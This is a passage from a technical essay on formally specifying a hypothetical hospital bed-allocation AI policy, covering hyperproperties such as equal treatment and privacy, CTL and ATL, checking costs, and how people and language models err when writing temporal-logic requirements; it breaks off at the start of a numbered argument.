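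A careful revision may not need to change the guarantees. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared channel on a chip. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, but then it becomes inactive. An earlier method deleted this assumption, along with the guarantee that no device gets access while the arbiter is inactive. Georgescu and colleagues point out that weakening "always active" to "active infinitely often" is enough to keep all the guarantees. Similarly, a hospital whose discharge lounge unexpectedly closes one night could replace "the lounge is always open" with "the lounge reopens infinitely often".

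When several revisions are possible, they prefer the one with the stronger guarantees or, if the guarantees are equally strong, the one with the stronger assumptions. They depart from the usual advice to assume as little as possible because a program that relaxes its assumptions too far after one surprise may have to give up guarantees after the next. If two revisions preserve different guarantees and neither set implies the other, logic gives no ranking, so they leave the choice to "a domain-aware stakeholder".

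Their example of such a conflict is a mine pump. One guarantee says that the pump runs when the water is high, and another says that it stays off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, a simple method that only deletes formulas can either drop the methane guarantee, which gives a controller that always runs the pump, or drop the water guarantee, which gives one that never runs it. Georgescu and colleagues say that anybody who knows what the words mean would keep the methane guarantee, but a program can't determine this from the formulas alone.

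Their more refined method weakens formulas instead of deleting them, and for the mine pump it returns a single specification. They report that all the original guarantees survive in each of the five case studies, and that the mine pump no longer needs a stakeholder's decision. The specification in their appendix doesn't support this. The water guarantee is intact, but the method has weakened the methane guarantee, which protects the miners from an explosion. The pump may now run after a methane reading if both water and methane are high in the next step, and an added condition requires only that the pump eventually go off.

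The new assumption, that water and methane are never both high while the pump is on, causes a further problem because the controller can make it false by operating the pump. In the specification as printed, the controller has to do this. Suppose both readings are high and the pump stays off. If the methane clears by the next step, the water guarantee requires the pump to be on in that step and the methane guarantee requires it to be off, so the controller loses. It can avoid this only by switching the pump on while both readings are high, which breaks the assumption and ends all of its obligations. Unless the appendix contains a misprint, the revised specification is realizable only because the controller can do what the methane guarantee was meant to prevent.

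A hospital that revised its specification this way could weaken one party's guarantee without anyone deciding to. The program's input lists assumptions and guarantees, but not which party each guarantee belongs to or how much depends on it. The method is also slow even for small problems. The mine pump has three variables, and the program went through 4,571 candidate specifications to find its answer. Georgescu and colleagues recommend working out revisions in advance for failures that designers can foresee.

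They leave it to future work to let stakeholders rank the guarantees. They doubt that stakeholders in large industrial projects would know enough about the details to rank them well, and suggest that a program might derive a ranking from principles written in ordinary language, such as the client's wishes, the manufacturer's priorities and the law.

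## Which concerns fall outside these fragments, and are they always costly to check?

GR(1) still excludes four of the hospital's six demands: equal treatment, privacy, a reachable appeal, and a limit on harm relative to doing nothing. All three fragments are parts of LTL, and an LTL formula describes one trace at a time, so accepting all of LTL would not admit these demands either. Excluding some of them saves the hospital much more computation than excluding others.

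### Why equal treatment is not a trace property

Suppose the equality body demands that if two runs agree on everything that may legitimately affect an allocation, the policy must make the same bed offers in both. Suppose also that somebody claims a trace property P expresses this demand, so that a system treats patients equally exactly when each of its traces has P.

No trace property can express equal treatment of patients. If a property P did, a system would treat patients equally exactly when all its traces had P. A system that can produce only one trace treats patients equally, because there is no other run to compare with, so that trace would have P. Since any trace could be the only one a system produces, every trace would have P and every system would pass, including one that sends patients from poor postcodes to corridor beds.

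Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016) prove a general version in *Deciding Hyperproperties*. If a system satisfies a requirement about all pairs of its traces, each trace also satisfies the LTL formula we get by ignoring which trace each statement refers to. For equal treatment, that formula requires only that a trace with the same data as itself has the same offers as itself, which is always true.

HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, solves this problem by giving the traces names. A formula starts with a list of "for all traces" and "there exists a trace", and then uses the LTL operators on statements that mention the named traces. The equality body could write:

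for all traces π and π′: always (case_π = case_π′) implies always (offer_π = offer_π′)

Here "case" stands for everything that may legitimately matter, and "offer" for the bed the policy offers. The equality body has to choose carefully what "case" includes. If "case" omits the free beds on each ward, for example, almost any policy will fail, because the same patient gets a different offer on a busier night.

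The formula also has a loophole. If the policy puts one of two identical patients in a corridor bed and she gets worse because of it, her clinical data will differ from the other patient's. The two runs then no longer agree "always", so the formula permits the unequal offer that caused the difference. Finkbeiner and Hahn describe a stronger formula for a similar requirement in computer security, in which outputs may differ only once the inputs have differed. At the hospital, the offers would have to match for as long as the cases had matched, so the corridor bed would count as a violation.

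### Checking two runs at once

A model checker can handle this demand by self-composition. It builds a system of two copies of the hospital running side by side, so each run of the new system is a pair of runs of the old one. Equal treatment then becomes an ordinary safety property of the pair, namely that the two copies' offers never differ as long as their cases have agreed so far. The checker can use the same search as for the nurses' capacity demand.

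Two copies of a model with 1,000,000 states can form up to 10¹² pairs. If each state has ten successors, each pair has a hundred, so a full search follows up to 10¹⁴ arrows. At a million arrows per second, this takes about three years.

Most of these pairs don't matter, because the search can abandon a pair as soon as the two cases differ in something that is allowed to matter. Suppose the model records only one thing that isn't allowed to matter, the patient's postcode, in 20 groups. The model must record it somehow, or the checker has nothing to compare. The 1,000,000 states are then 50,000 situations with 20 postcode groups each. Only pairs in the same situation need a search, which leaves 50,000 × 20 × 20, or 20 million, pairs. At the same speed, that takes about half an hour.

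Finkbeiner (2023) reports in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that demands using only "for all" or only "there exists" over traces can be checked in nondeterministic logarithmic space in the size of the model. The checker only has to remember its current position in each copy of the model, and the time grows polynomially. LTL checking is in the same class if the formula stays fixed, but for a model with a million states, it involves a million states, while a demand relating two traces involves a million million combinations. Each further trace multiplies the number of combinations by another million.

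An equality body could also look for unequal treatment in records of past runs. A monitor has to keep old traces and compare each new one with all of them. With 10,000 runs, there are about 50 million pairs to compare. Finkbeiner notes that monitoring tools reduce this work by grouping stored traces that begin the same way and by skipping comparisons that symmetry makes redundant.

### Ties

When two equally ill patients need the last bed, a policy that tosses a coin may offer it to one of them in one run and not in another, although everything relevant is the same. The policy fails the strict demand, but many people would consider it fair.

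The equality body might prefer to demand symmetry, which Finkbeiner and Hahn illustrate with clients competing for a shared resource. For every run and every way of swapping the clients, there must be a run in which the clients get access in the swapped order. A policy that tosses a coin meets this requirement, but one that always favours the lower patient number does not. Lamport's bakery algorithm, which controls access by giving customers numbered tickets, fails for much the same reason.

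The new wording contains "there exists", so the formula now mixes the two kinds of quantifier. Logicians call each switch from one kind to the other an alternation. The new requirement is also weaker than it looks. The swapped run only has to be possible, so a coin that favoured one postcode 99 times out of 100 would meet the requirement.

### Privacy

The data protection officer's demand has the same mixed form. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of free beds on each ward every hour, and a patient's infection is secret. Noninference, one way to state the demand, reads as follows, with "infection" standing for the secret and "public" for everything an outsider can see:

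for all traces π there exists a trace π′: always (no infection in π′, and public_π = public_π′)

For every run, there must be another possible run without any infection that looks the same from outside, so an outsider who studies the published figures can never be certain that somebody was infected. A requirement on all pairs of runs, such as "the published figures depend only on public information", would be simpler to check. But the hospital would fail it even if it leaked nothing about infections, because the figures also depend on unpublished arrivals and discharges. With "there exists", the infection-free run can have different arrivals and discharges that produce the same figures.

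Noninference protects the secret that a patient is infected, but not the secret that a patient is healthy. If a certain pattern of free beds occurs only when nobody is infected, an outsider who sees it learns that a particular patient is healthy. Generalized noninterference closes this gap by requiring that, for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secrets of one with the public record of the other, so every public record is compatible with every secret.

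Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, work through a small case in which an editor decides on articles after reading the reviews. A reviewer who belongs to the system may know about the articles assigned to him, but should learn nothing about the others. They try three editors:

- One always chooses the most favourable decision that a reviewer proposed for the article. Two runs with the same reviews then have the same decision, so even the strict demand about pairs holds.
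- Another picks any of the decisions that the article's reviewers proposed. The strict demand fails, because the same reviews can lead to different decisions, but generalized noninterference holds, since the variation has nothing to do with other articles.
- The last picks from the decisions that reviewers proposed for any article. Generalized noninterference fails, because a decision can now reveal what reviewers thought of an article that is none of this reviewer's business.

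The second editor leaks nothing, yet a rule that admitted only demands about all pairs would have no accurate way to clear him.

These formulas still cover only which runs are possible, not how likely they are. If the hospital closes a ward in 99 per cent of runs with an infection and in 1 per cent of runs without one, noninference can hold although a closed ward is strong evidence of an infection. Clarkson and colleagues show how to limit the amount of leakage when the system is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely. Such a system leaks at most n bits if no 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public inputs all have different public outputs. This formula has no alternation, so checking it is in the same complexity class as checking equal treatment. But a limit of one bit requires three copies of the hospital, with up to 10¹⁸ combinations, and a limit of three bits requires nine copies, with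 up to 10⁵⁴.

### The price of an alternation

To check noninference, the program looks for a run without a suitable partner. It follows a run hour by hour and keeps track of every state that a partner could be in. If no such states remain, the run has no partner and the published figures reveal the secret. The program has to track all these states, rather than choose one partner as it goes, because the right choice may depend on what happens later. If an ambulance arrives in hour 50, for example, the partner run, which has no infection, may have needed a different discharge in hour 3.

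With 1,000,000 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of states, a number with about 300,000 digits. Storing one set takes only a million bits, so the problem needs little memory, but it may take a great deal of time. Finkbeiner lists demands with one alternation as PSPACE-complete in the size of the model. A short formula kept the exponential growth small for LTL, where it came from the formula's length, but doesn't help here because the growth comes from the model.

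Noninference and generalized noninterference each have one quantifier alternation. Each further alternation adds an exponential to the worst-case space needed. The problem is complete for exponential space with two alternations and for doubly exponential space with three.

A bounded horizon helps here, although it saved little or nothing for a finished policy judged by trace properties. If the hospital's model covers 168 hours and then stops, no state can occur twice, so the graph has no loops. According to Finkbeiner's table, checking a demand with one quantifier alternation is then complete for NP or for its complement class, coNP, depending on the order of the quantifiers. For tree-shaped models, checking any HyperLTL demand takes only logarithmic space in the size of the tree. But a tree of all possible weeks with ten successors per hour has 10¹⁶⁸ branches, so the saving is relative to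 a model too large to build.

### An appeal that stays possible

The ombudsman wants an appeal to a human to stay reachable. Two small systems show why no LTL formula can express this:

- System A has two states. In "waiting", the patient can wait another hour or move to "human review", and from then on the review continues for ever.
- System B has the same two states and a dead end. The record also shows the dead end as "waiting", but the only thing that can follow it is the dead end itself. Perhaps the appeal form is still on the screen but now goes to an inbox that nobody reads. The system can slip from the real waiting state into the dead end at any hour.

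In system A, a patient either waits forever or waits for some hours and then gets a review. System B produces the same traces, since a run that enters the dead end looks like a run in which the patient never appealed. The result of an LTL or HyperLTL formula depends only on the set of traces, so every such formula gives the same result for both systems, although only system A keeps an appeal possible. This argument assumes that the record does not show the broken inbox. If it did, a safety property could forbid the fault.

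Computation tree logic, or CTL, can tell the two systems apart. In CTL, each temporal operator comes with a phrase that fixes which futures count, "on all paths" or "on some path". The ombudsman's demand is:

on all paths, always (on some path, eventually human review)

CTL cannot express everything that LTL can. For example, the requirement that the hospital eventually stop using corridor beds for good can be written in LTL with two operators, but no CTL formula expresses it.

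Checking takes little work. The program searches backwards along the arrows from the states with a human review, marking every state from which a review is reachable. It then searches forwards from the starting state and reports an error if it reaches an unmarked state. Each search follows each of the ten million arrows at most once, so together they take about 20 seconds, the same as for the patients' association's "eventually answered". Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Prasad Sistla showed in 1986 that the time to check any CTL formula is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, without the factor of 2ⁿ that applies to LTL.

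### Who can bring the appeal about?

The CTL demand that a review be reachable "on some path" may be weaker than the ombudsman thinks. If an appeal needs a doctor's signature, there is always a path on which the doctor signs, so the demand holds even if every doctor refuses in practice. The ombudsman probably wants the patient to be able to secure a review whatever the doctors do.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, replaces "on some path" with a statement about what a given party can ensure. The demand becomes "on all paths, always (the patient can ensure that eventually there is a human review)". Checking it means solving a simple game. The program starts with the set of review states and, in a single loop, enlarges it with the force operation from the GR(1) algorithm until it stops growing. Here the patient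 takes the role that the policy has in GR(1).

Checking time is again proportional to the number of arrows, but the model now has to show who makes which choice. If each of twenty parties could choose between two actions every hour, every state would have about a million combinations of choices. ATL also assumes that everyone can see the current state. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Laurențiu Țiplea proved in 2011 that if patients have to decide from what they have seen so far, no program can answer every case correctly.

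### Harm that inaction would have avoided

The health regulator wants the probability that the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it not acted to stay below 10⁻⁴. As with equal treatment, the checker can run two copies of the hospital side by side, one with the AI system and one with the staff allocating beds as they do today. Both copies must face the same random events, written ω in the regulator's formula. If chance determines everything else, the two copies together form a Markov chain with up to 10¹² states, and computing the probability of harm over a fixed period takes time polynomial in that number.

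Defining "the same luck" is harder. Suppose 3 per cent of patients come to harm with the AI system and 3 per cent without it. If they are the same patients, the AI system adds no harm. If they are all different, it harms 3 per cent of patients who would otherwise have been unharmed. Separate models of the two situations cannot show which is the case, even if each is perfectly accurate. Nor can a clinical trial, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the AI system. The analysts have to supply a causal account of which patient reacts to what, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that account.

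Leaving the doctors' choices open makes checking harder. If the worst case may include any behaviour, doctors could make mistakes only in the copy with the AI system, and those mistakes would count against the policy. The regulator would have to decide which choices stay the same in both copies. In 2020, Erika Ábrahám, Ezio Bartocci and colleagues showed that for a general logic that compares probabilities across runs, checking a Markov decision process is undecidable if the open choices may depend on earlier states and on chance. It becomes decidable if each choice depends only on the current state and involves no chance.

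Simulation is a quick alternative if the regulator accepts statistical evidence and the doctors' choices have probabilities. If no added harm occurs in 30,000 random draws of the unknowns, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of added harm is below 10⁻⁴. Simulating one year twice for each draw takes about 530 million steps, or nine minutes at a million steps per second.

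### The excluded demands side by side

The table compares the demands with the association's deadline, which a safety-only limit admits. The times rest on the same assumptions as before.

| Demand | Language | What the checker searches | Work for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within 30 hours | Safety LTL | Up to 31 million pairs of state and counter | About 5 minutes |
| Appeal stays reachable | CTL | 1 million states, twice | About 20 seconds |
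| Patient can secure a review | ATL | 1 million states, twice | About 20 seconds, if everyone can see the state and there are no more arrows |
| Same case, same offer | HyperLTL, "for all" only | Up to 10¹² pairs | From half an hour to three years |
| Symmetry between patients; noninference | HyperLTL, one alternation | Sets of states, up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them | Exponential in the worst case |
| Added harm below 10⁻⁴ | Probability over pairs of runs | Up to 10¹² pairs | Polynomial, once the model fixes the shared luck and the doctors' choices |

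If the goal is to limit the work of checking, there is no reason to exclude the ombudsman's demand, a moderate reason to exclude the strict form of equal treatment, and a good reason to worry about privacy. All three limits treat these demands alike because they sort formulas by the kind of thing each one describes, which is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check.

### How often the worst case happens

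The theoretical bound for checking privacy demands is high enough to seem prohibitive, but checks in one set of tests stayed far below it. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *AutoHyper*, presented the first model checker that can in principle settle any HyperLTL demand about a finite system. They tested it on random systems and random formulas with one to four alternations. For each alternation, the program has to complement an automaton, which means building one that accepts exactly the traces the original rejects. In theory, each complementation takes exponentially longer than the one before. In the tests, each took barely longer, and sometimes less time, because the automata stayed far smaller than the bound allows.

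Random formulas may be easier than the ones people write, so the AutoHyper evaluation also used problems from the research literature. The systems were small, with 5 to 4,941 states. AutoHyper checked the largest, a data structure with a known bug, in 96 seconds. Size did not reliably predict difficulty. For generalized noninterference, one program with 291 states took 1.5 seconds, but three of the four solvers AutoHyper can use failed on another with 225 states, and the fourth took 45 seconds.

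They also tested a shortcut that avoids sets of states. The program treats the search for a partner run as a game in which the partner must choose each step without knowing the future. This takes polynomial time in the size of the system, but it can only prove that the demand holds, not that it fails. In the random tests, the demand held in 61.1 per cent of cases and the game proved it in 60.4 per cent, so the missing foresight rarely mattered. However, the version they used was not faster in practice on larger systems.

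Tools have improved since then. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) keeps AutoHyper's algorithm but divides the formulas and automata into smaller parts, and does not list separate states for variables that never change or that nothing constrains from one step to the next. In a comparison of six tools on 120 published problems, run on a laptop with a limit of 1,000 seconds, OmegaHyper settled 113. On the largest bakery algorithm problem, it took 0.8 seconds, compared with 24 for the current version of AutoHyper.

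The problems include the peer-review system with the three editors, in a version that requires generalized noninterference over three traces. Where this property holds, OmegaHyper proved it within 90 seconds for what appear to be two reviewers and two articles. With three of each, the combined model of the three traces had about 10²⁶ states. None of the six tools could prove the property, and OmegaHyper ran out of time or memory before the check began. The property fails for the editor who looks at every article, and there another tool found a leak in 1.7 seconds, although the model was even larger.

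This is because some tools search only for short counterexamples, and a short leak can be easy to find even in a huge system. Of the 37 problems that OmegaHyper settled and these tools did not, 34 required proving that no suitable run exists. So a data protection officer could often learn quickly that a policy leaks, but may never get a proof that it doesn't.

The tests provide less evidence about demands with several alternations, since only two of the 120 problems have more than one. They also make the method look better than it would on the hospital's model, because OmegaHyper still has to list every combination of the variables that change over time, and nearly everything in that model changes. These tools probably can't prove noninference for all 1,000,000 states, but they might be able to prove it for a single ward.

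### Constructing a policy, and finding conflicts

The ranking of concerns by difficulty changes if the hospital wants a program to construct the policy rather than check it. Synthesis from HyperLTL is undecidable in general, and Finkbeiner explains that this is true even for formulas with only two "for all" quantifiers. By comparing two traces, such a formula can require one part of a system to act only on what it can observe, and synthesizing several components that each observe different things was already known to be undecidable. Strict equal treatment, which a checker can handle by pairing states, therefore belongs to a class for which no general synthesis program can exist.

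The hospital can still use a narrower method. If the program may only delete some of the policy's options in a fixed model, there are finitely many results to try, so the problem becomes decidable. Finkbeiner describes work that combines the two approaches by first synthesizing the most permissive policy that meets a safety property and then removing the options that violate the hyperproperty.

With twenty parties, the designers may also want to check whether the demands contradict one another before building anything. For demands with only "for all" quantifiers, Finkbeiner and Hahn showed that this check is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL. Passing it tells the designers little, because a system with a single possible run counts as a solution and treats everyone equally. Once "there exists" may follow "for all", the question is undecidable. Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2025) proved in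 *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* that, for full HyperLTL, no program can even be guaranteed to eventually confirm every consistent set of demands. Given enough time, the designers can check any finished policy against the privacy demand, but no program can always tell them in advance whether some system could satisfy that demand together with all the others.

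## Can an excluded concern be rewritten to fit?

The three limits apply to the form of a demand, so a party whose demand has the wrong form can look for a permitted one to replace it. In the best case, exactly the same policies meet both demands. Otherwise, the party has to choose a demand that is stricter or looser than the original.

### Adding memory and labels to the model

Exact rewriting usually works by adding information to the model. Suppose a stakeholder wants no patient to leave unless a doctor signed the discharge at some earlier hour. The model can record this with a yes-or-no variable, "signed", which is false when the patient arrives and stays true once a doctor signs. The requirement is then that no patient leaves while "signed" is false, which a checker can test in each hour separately. The same method works for any requirement about the past that needs only a finite memory,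 though each extra variable can double the number of states.

A label can also record what can happen later. The CTL check already marks every state from which a human review is reachable. If the designers add this mark to the model as a label, the ombudsman's demand becomes "the hospital never enters a state without this label", which is a safety property, and the amount of computation stays the same. But which states get the label depends on the policy, so the ombudsman can't list them in advance, and the designers have to agree to compute the labels for every policy they check. Equal treatment also becomes a safety property if the designers supply a model with two copies of the hospital side by side. So a safety-only rule excludes these two parties only if they have to use the original model.

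### Turning "eventually" into "never"

The association's demand that "every request eventually gets an answer" can be rewritten as a safety property if the model is finite and we ignore probabilities. A hospital with 1,000,000 states must repeat a state within 1,000,000 hours. If a request can stay open that long, the hospital can go round the same loop again and leave it open for ever. On this model, the demand therefore means the same as "an answer within 1,000,000 hours", or 114 years.

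A monitor for this deadline would need a million values. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, describe such a counter only as an illustration, and then give a method that looks for the repeated state directly. Adapted to the association's demand, it works like this:

1. The checker adds the variable "open" from the GR(1) version of the demand, which is true while a request is waiting. The model now has up to 2,000,000 states.
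2. At some hour when "open" is true, the checker saves a copy of the current state. It can't know whether the hospital will ever return to that state, so the search tries every such hour, as well as not saving at all. It saves at most one copy per run.
3. From then on, a flag records whether "open" has been false at any time since the checker saved the copy.
4. The checker searches for a moment when the current state equals the copy and "open" has been true throughout. If it finds one, the hospital can repeat that stretch for ever, and the request never gets an answer. If it finds none, every request eventually gets an answer.

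Step 4 is a search for a bad state, which any safety checker can do. But each state now also includes a flag and either a saved copy of some state or no copy. Biere and colleagues give a maximum of 2·|S|·(|S| + 1) states, where |S| is the number before the translation. For 2,000,000 original states, that is about 8 × 10¹². At the speed assumed earlier, searching them all would take two and a half years, compared with 20 seconds for the direct check.

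Biere and colleagues wanted to help engineers whose commercial tools checked only safety properties and who had no access to the tools' source code. They tested the method on a protocol that devices on a FireWire connection use to elect a leader. On the correct protocol, the translated check took up to six times as much time and memory as the direct one. In the largest network, which had four devices, it took 1,376 seconds instead of 357. On a faulty version, it took about 1.6 to 3.1 times as long, but the method finds the shortest possible run that shows the error. The slowdown was much smaller than the squared number of states would suggest, partly because their tool worked on whole sets of states at once.

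The method doesn't work for synthesis, because the policy's choices could depend on which state the program had saved, and it would only have to avoid that one. Suppose the hospital can stay in state A or state B indefinitely, and nobody gets an answer in either. If the program saves A, the policy moves to B and stays there. It never returns to the saved state, so it wins the game without answering anyone.

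### A number that has to fall

The saved copy also needs a finite model, because a run with continuous quantities, such as the oxygen level in a tank, may never return to exactly the same state. A ranking function can work in both cases. It assigns each state a non-negative whole number that falls at every step until the awaited event happens. The number can't fall forever, so the event must happen. Robert Floyd used this kind of argument in 1967 to prove that computer programs finish.

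Suppose a bed becomes free at least every 12 hours and the policy serves patients in order, except that urgent patients may overtake anyone a limited number of times. For a waiting patient, we can define:

rank = 12 × (patients ahead + overtakings still allowed) + hours until the next bed must be free

With five patients ahead, three overtakings left and at most 12 hours until the next bed becomes free, the rank is 12 × (5 + 3) + 12 = 108. If no bed becomes free in the next hour, the last term falls by one. If a bed does become free, the first term falls by 12 and the last rises by at most 11. An overtaking adds one patient ahead and uses up one permission, so it leaves the rank unchanged. The rank therefore falls by at least one every hour, and the patient waits at most 108 hours.

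A checker confirms a ranking function by comparing each state with its possible successors, which takes about ten seconds for the hospital's ten million arrows. If the model is finite, a program can compute the function by working out the longest possible remaining wait in each state. That takes about as long as the direct check, so the hospital saves no time, but the association gets a list of numbers that it can confirm with a short program of its own. If the model has continuous quantities, somebody has to find the function, and no method always succeeds. Researchers have trained neural networks to serve as ranking functions, but then a verifier has to check the network too.

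A probabilistic version covers cases in which no deadline holds on every run. In the earlier example, each open request has a 10 per cent chance of being answered each hour. If the rank is 10 while the request is open and 0 afterwards, the average rank of an open request one hour later is 9. A request is answered with probability one if its rank falls on average by at least a fixed positive amount in every hour while it is open.

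A ranking function suits a particular policy. If the association wrote the formula above into its demand, it would exclude policies that answer everybody in a different order. It would do better to keep its demand as it is and ask the hospital to supply a ranking function with the policy. A safety-only rule could allow this, because the checker would then test a condition on pairs of consecutive states.

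### Translating formulas into GR(1) monitors

Under a GR(1) limit, the association needs only the variable "open". More complicated demands need monitors that are harder to design, which early users of GR(1) synthesis wrote by hand. Morgenstern and Schneider (2011), in *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis*, automated this work for a large part of LTL. Their program accepts any formula whose form shows that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise it, whereas the pattern templates cover a fixed catalogue. The program may reject a formula that would have fitted, but it never accepts one that doesn't. They report that, in practice, it rejects essentially no GR(1) formula.

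The program builds a nondeterministic automaton for violations, which accepts a run if it can stay in certain "good" states from some point on. The program then tracks two sets: the states this automaton might be in now, and those it might have reached without leaving the good states since the last reset. Whenever the second set becomes empty, the program resets it. If this happens infinitely often, the automaton can't stay in its good states forever, so the run satisfies the demand. The condition that the second set is empty infinitely often is a GR(1) guarantee.

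An automaton with n states gives up to 3ⁿ combinations of the two sets, because each state can be in neither set, in the first only, or in both. Ten states give up to 59,049 combinations. The hospital translates each demand only once, but the variables that record the sets enlarge every synthesis game that includes the demand.

Exact rewriting can therefore satisfy a language limit without reducing the work, because the checker must then handle a larger model, or someone must compute the labels or find the ranking function. For a language limit to save computation, designers also need to limit what parties may add to the model.

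### Stronger and weaker substitutes

Suppose the designers refuse to supply the doubled model, so the equality body has to replace equal treatment with a trace property. It could demand that the hospital admit a patient exactly when their clinical score, from 0 to 100, is at least 70. Any compliant policy treats patients with the same clinical data equally. But the demand also forbids a threshold of 65 and any policy that admits more patients when beds are empty. If more patients qualify than there are beds, it conflicts with the nurses' capacity limit.

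The equality body can't solve this by wording the demand more loosely. If a trace property allowed two runs with the same cases but different decisions, a policy that can produce both would comply and still treat patients unequally. So a trace property that guarantees equal treatment has to fix one decision for every case it allows. The equality body would then have to write the hospital's admission rule, though it only wanted to rule out discrimination.

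As a weaker substitute, an auditor could test the policy on 500 pairs of invented patients, one after another in a single run. The patients in each pair would differ only in postcode, and the policy would have to give both the same answer. Any policy that treats equal cases equally passes. If the auditor picks the pairs at random, a policy that discriminates in 1 per cent of cases has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing, but one that discriminates in 0.1 per cent of cases has a 61 per cent chance. If the developers know the pairs in advance, they can write a policy that is certain to pass but discriminates in all other cases.

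A substitute can thus reject an acceptable policy or certify an unacceptable one. It can cause only the first error if it is stronger than the original demand, and only the second if it is weaker. Wrong certifications are harder to notice because the hospital then has a valid proof of the wrong demand.

Some substitutes reject good policies and also accept bad ones. The equality body might demand that in every 1,000 requests, admission rates for any two postcode groups differ by at most five percentage points. A fair policy could fail this test because one district has older and sicker residents, while an unfair policy could pass by admitting enough people from a poor district but choosing them at random.

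For the association, a deadline is a stronger substitute, and a safety-only limit leaves it no useful weaker one.

### How well people write and read formulas

Rewriting can change the meaning of a demand without anyone noticing. Bruel, Ebersold and colleagues (2019), in *The role of formalism in system requirements*, discuss a requirement for an aircraft's landing gear. If the crew push the handle down and it stays down, then eventually the gears will be locked down and the doors closed. The grammar they were illustrating allows only one subject per requirement, so they split it in two:

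- If the handle is down and stays down, the gears will eventually be locked down.
- If the gears are locked down, the doors will eventually be closed.

If the original means that both things are true at the same moment, the new pair allows some runs that the original forbids, because the gears could unlock before the doors close. It also forbids some runs that the original allows, because its second sentence applies even when the crew have pulled the handle up again.

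People who know temporal logic often make mistakes with it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The students got 47 per cent of answers wrong when translating English sentences into LTL, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong. Error rates for reading formulas were lower, at 23 to 24 per cent for students and 15 per cent for researchers. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed misconceptions in an earlier round, so the rates for ordinary demands may be lower.

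The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". If the association forgot it at the start of its formula, the guarantee would cover only a request that arrives in the first hour. A few students also claimed that LTL couldn't express a sentence when it could. A party that made this mistake might give up a demand that the hospital would have accepted.

A party could have an expert write the specification and only approve the result, but that may not be much safer. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether specifications for a game of capture the flag were valid, meaning that every plan that met the specification would win the game. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numbers and time intervals. Participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications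 were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants were especially likely to accept specifications that allowed the team to lose. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Showing participants a formula, an English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. If the equality body's members judge proposed substitutes in the same way, they will probably approve some that don't protect anyone.

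Ready-made sentence patterns help people write correct specifications. In a controlled experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, found that people who used patterns wrote more correct specifications overall than those who used linear temporal logic (LTL) or an event-processing language. AutoTap, described in *Synthesizing and Repairing Trigger-Action Programs Using LTL Properties* (2019), lets people state rules for smart devices through an interface and translates them into LTL. In a user study, novices using AutoTap were significantly more likely to express some of the behaviours correctly.

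But patterns only partly solve the problem. According to *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools* (2023), ordinary users could generally pick a suitable smart-home template but only sometimes filled it in correctly. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues found that readers understood the common patterns well, but that designers can't assume readers' intuitions match the formal meaning.

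### Translation by language models

A party could also have a language model translate its demand into the specification language. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models from 2025 five attempts at each of 15 requirements from real software documents, and judged the formulas by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on 83 per cent of first attempts and the worst, GPT 5-mini, on 63 per cent. With five attempts, most of the models produced at least one correct formula for 93 per cent of the requirements. Somebody still has to pick out the correct formula, and Newcomb and Ochoa expect that this person would need to know some temporal logic.

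The length of a requirement poorly predicted its difficulty. The models did well when a condition led to a response, and badly on permissions and roles. One requirement allowed a manual override except in two situations, and only 17 per cent of the formulas for it were correct. Many required the override to be available when neither situation applied but did not forbid it otherwise, so a system that allowed it in either situation would still pass. At the hospital, "visitors may enter except during an outbreak" could become a formula that never keeps visitors out. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 errors in which a formula could be true although the system violated the requirement.

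They also let the models invent their own basic statements, such as "override is permitted". At the hospital, a formula has to use the variables of the existing world model. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested this harder task with an older model, GPT-4o, which got 8.3 per cent of the formulas right without examples and 14.7 per cent with five. Its main error was using names that didn't match the given context. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) likewise found that models can translate very well when given the basic statements, but do notably worse when they have to connect those statements to the state of the system. Newer models may do better, but the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks.

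Parties may be able to avoid writing formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user only accepts or rejects example runs. The program keeps a formula that fits the answers so far, looks for another that also fits, and shows the user a run that satisfies only one of them. For example, a user who wants a robot to deliver every parcel might reject a run with two pickups and one delivery, which rules out a formula that a single later delivery would satisfy.

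The association could probably state its demand this way, by rejecting runs in which a request stays open. The equality body could not. It would have to judge pairs of runs, and the program would have to search for formulas in a language such as HyperLTL.

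## Do the limits disadvantage some parties more than others?

All three limits exclude the equality body's demand, and each substitute it has tried either rules out acceptable policies or lets unfair ones through. The nurses can submit their capacity demand unchanged under two of the limits, and under a bounded horizon they only have to accept an end date. Perhaps the example just happens to be unkind to the equality body. The argument that the pattern is general has four premises:

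1. A language limit applies equally to every party.
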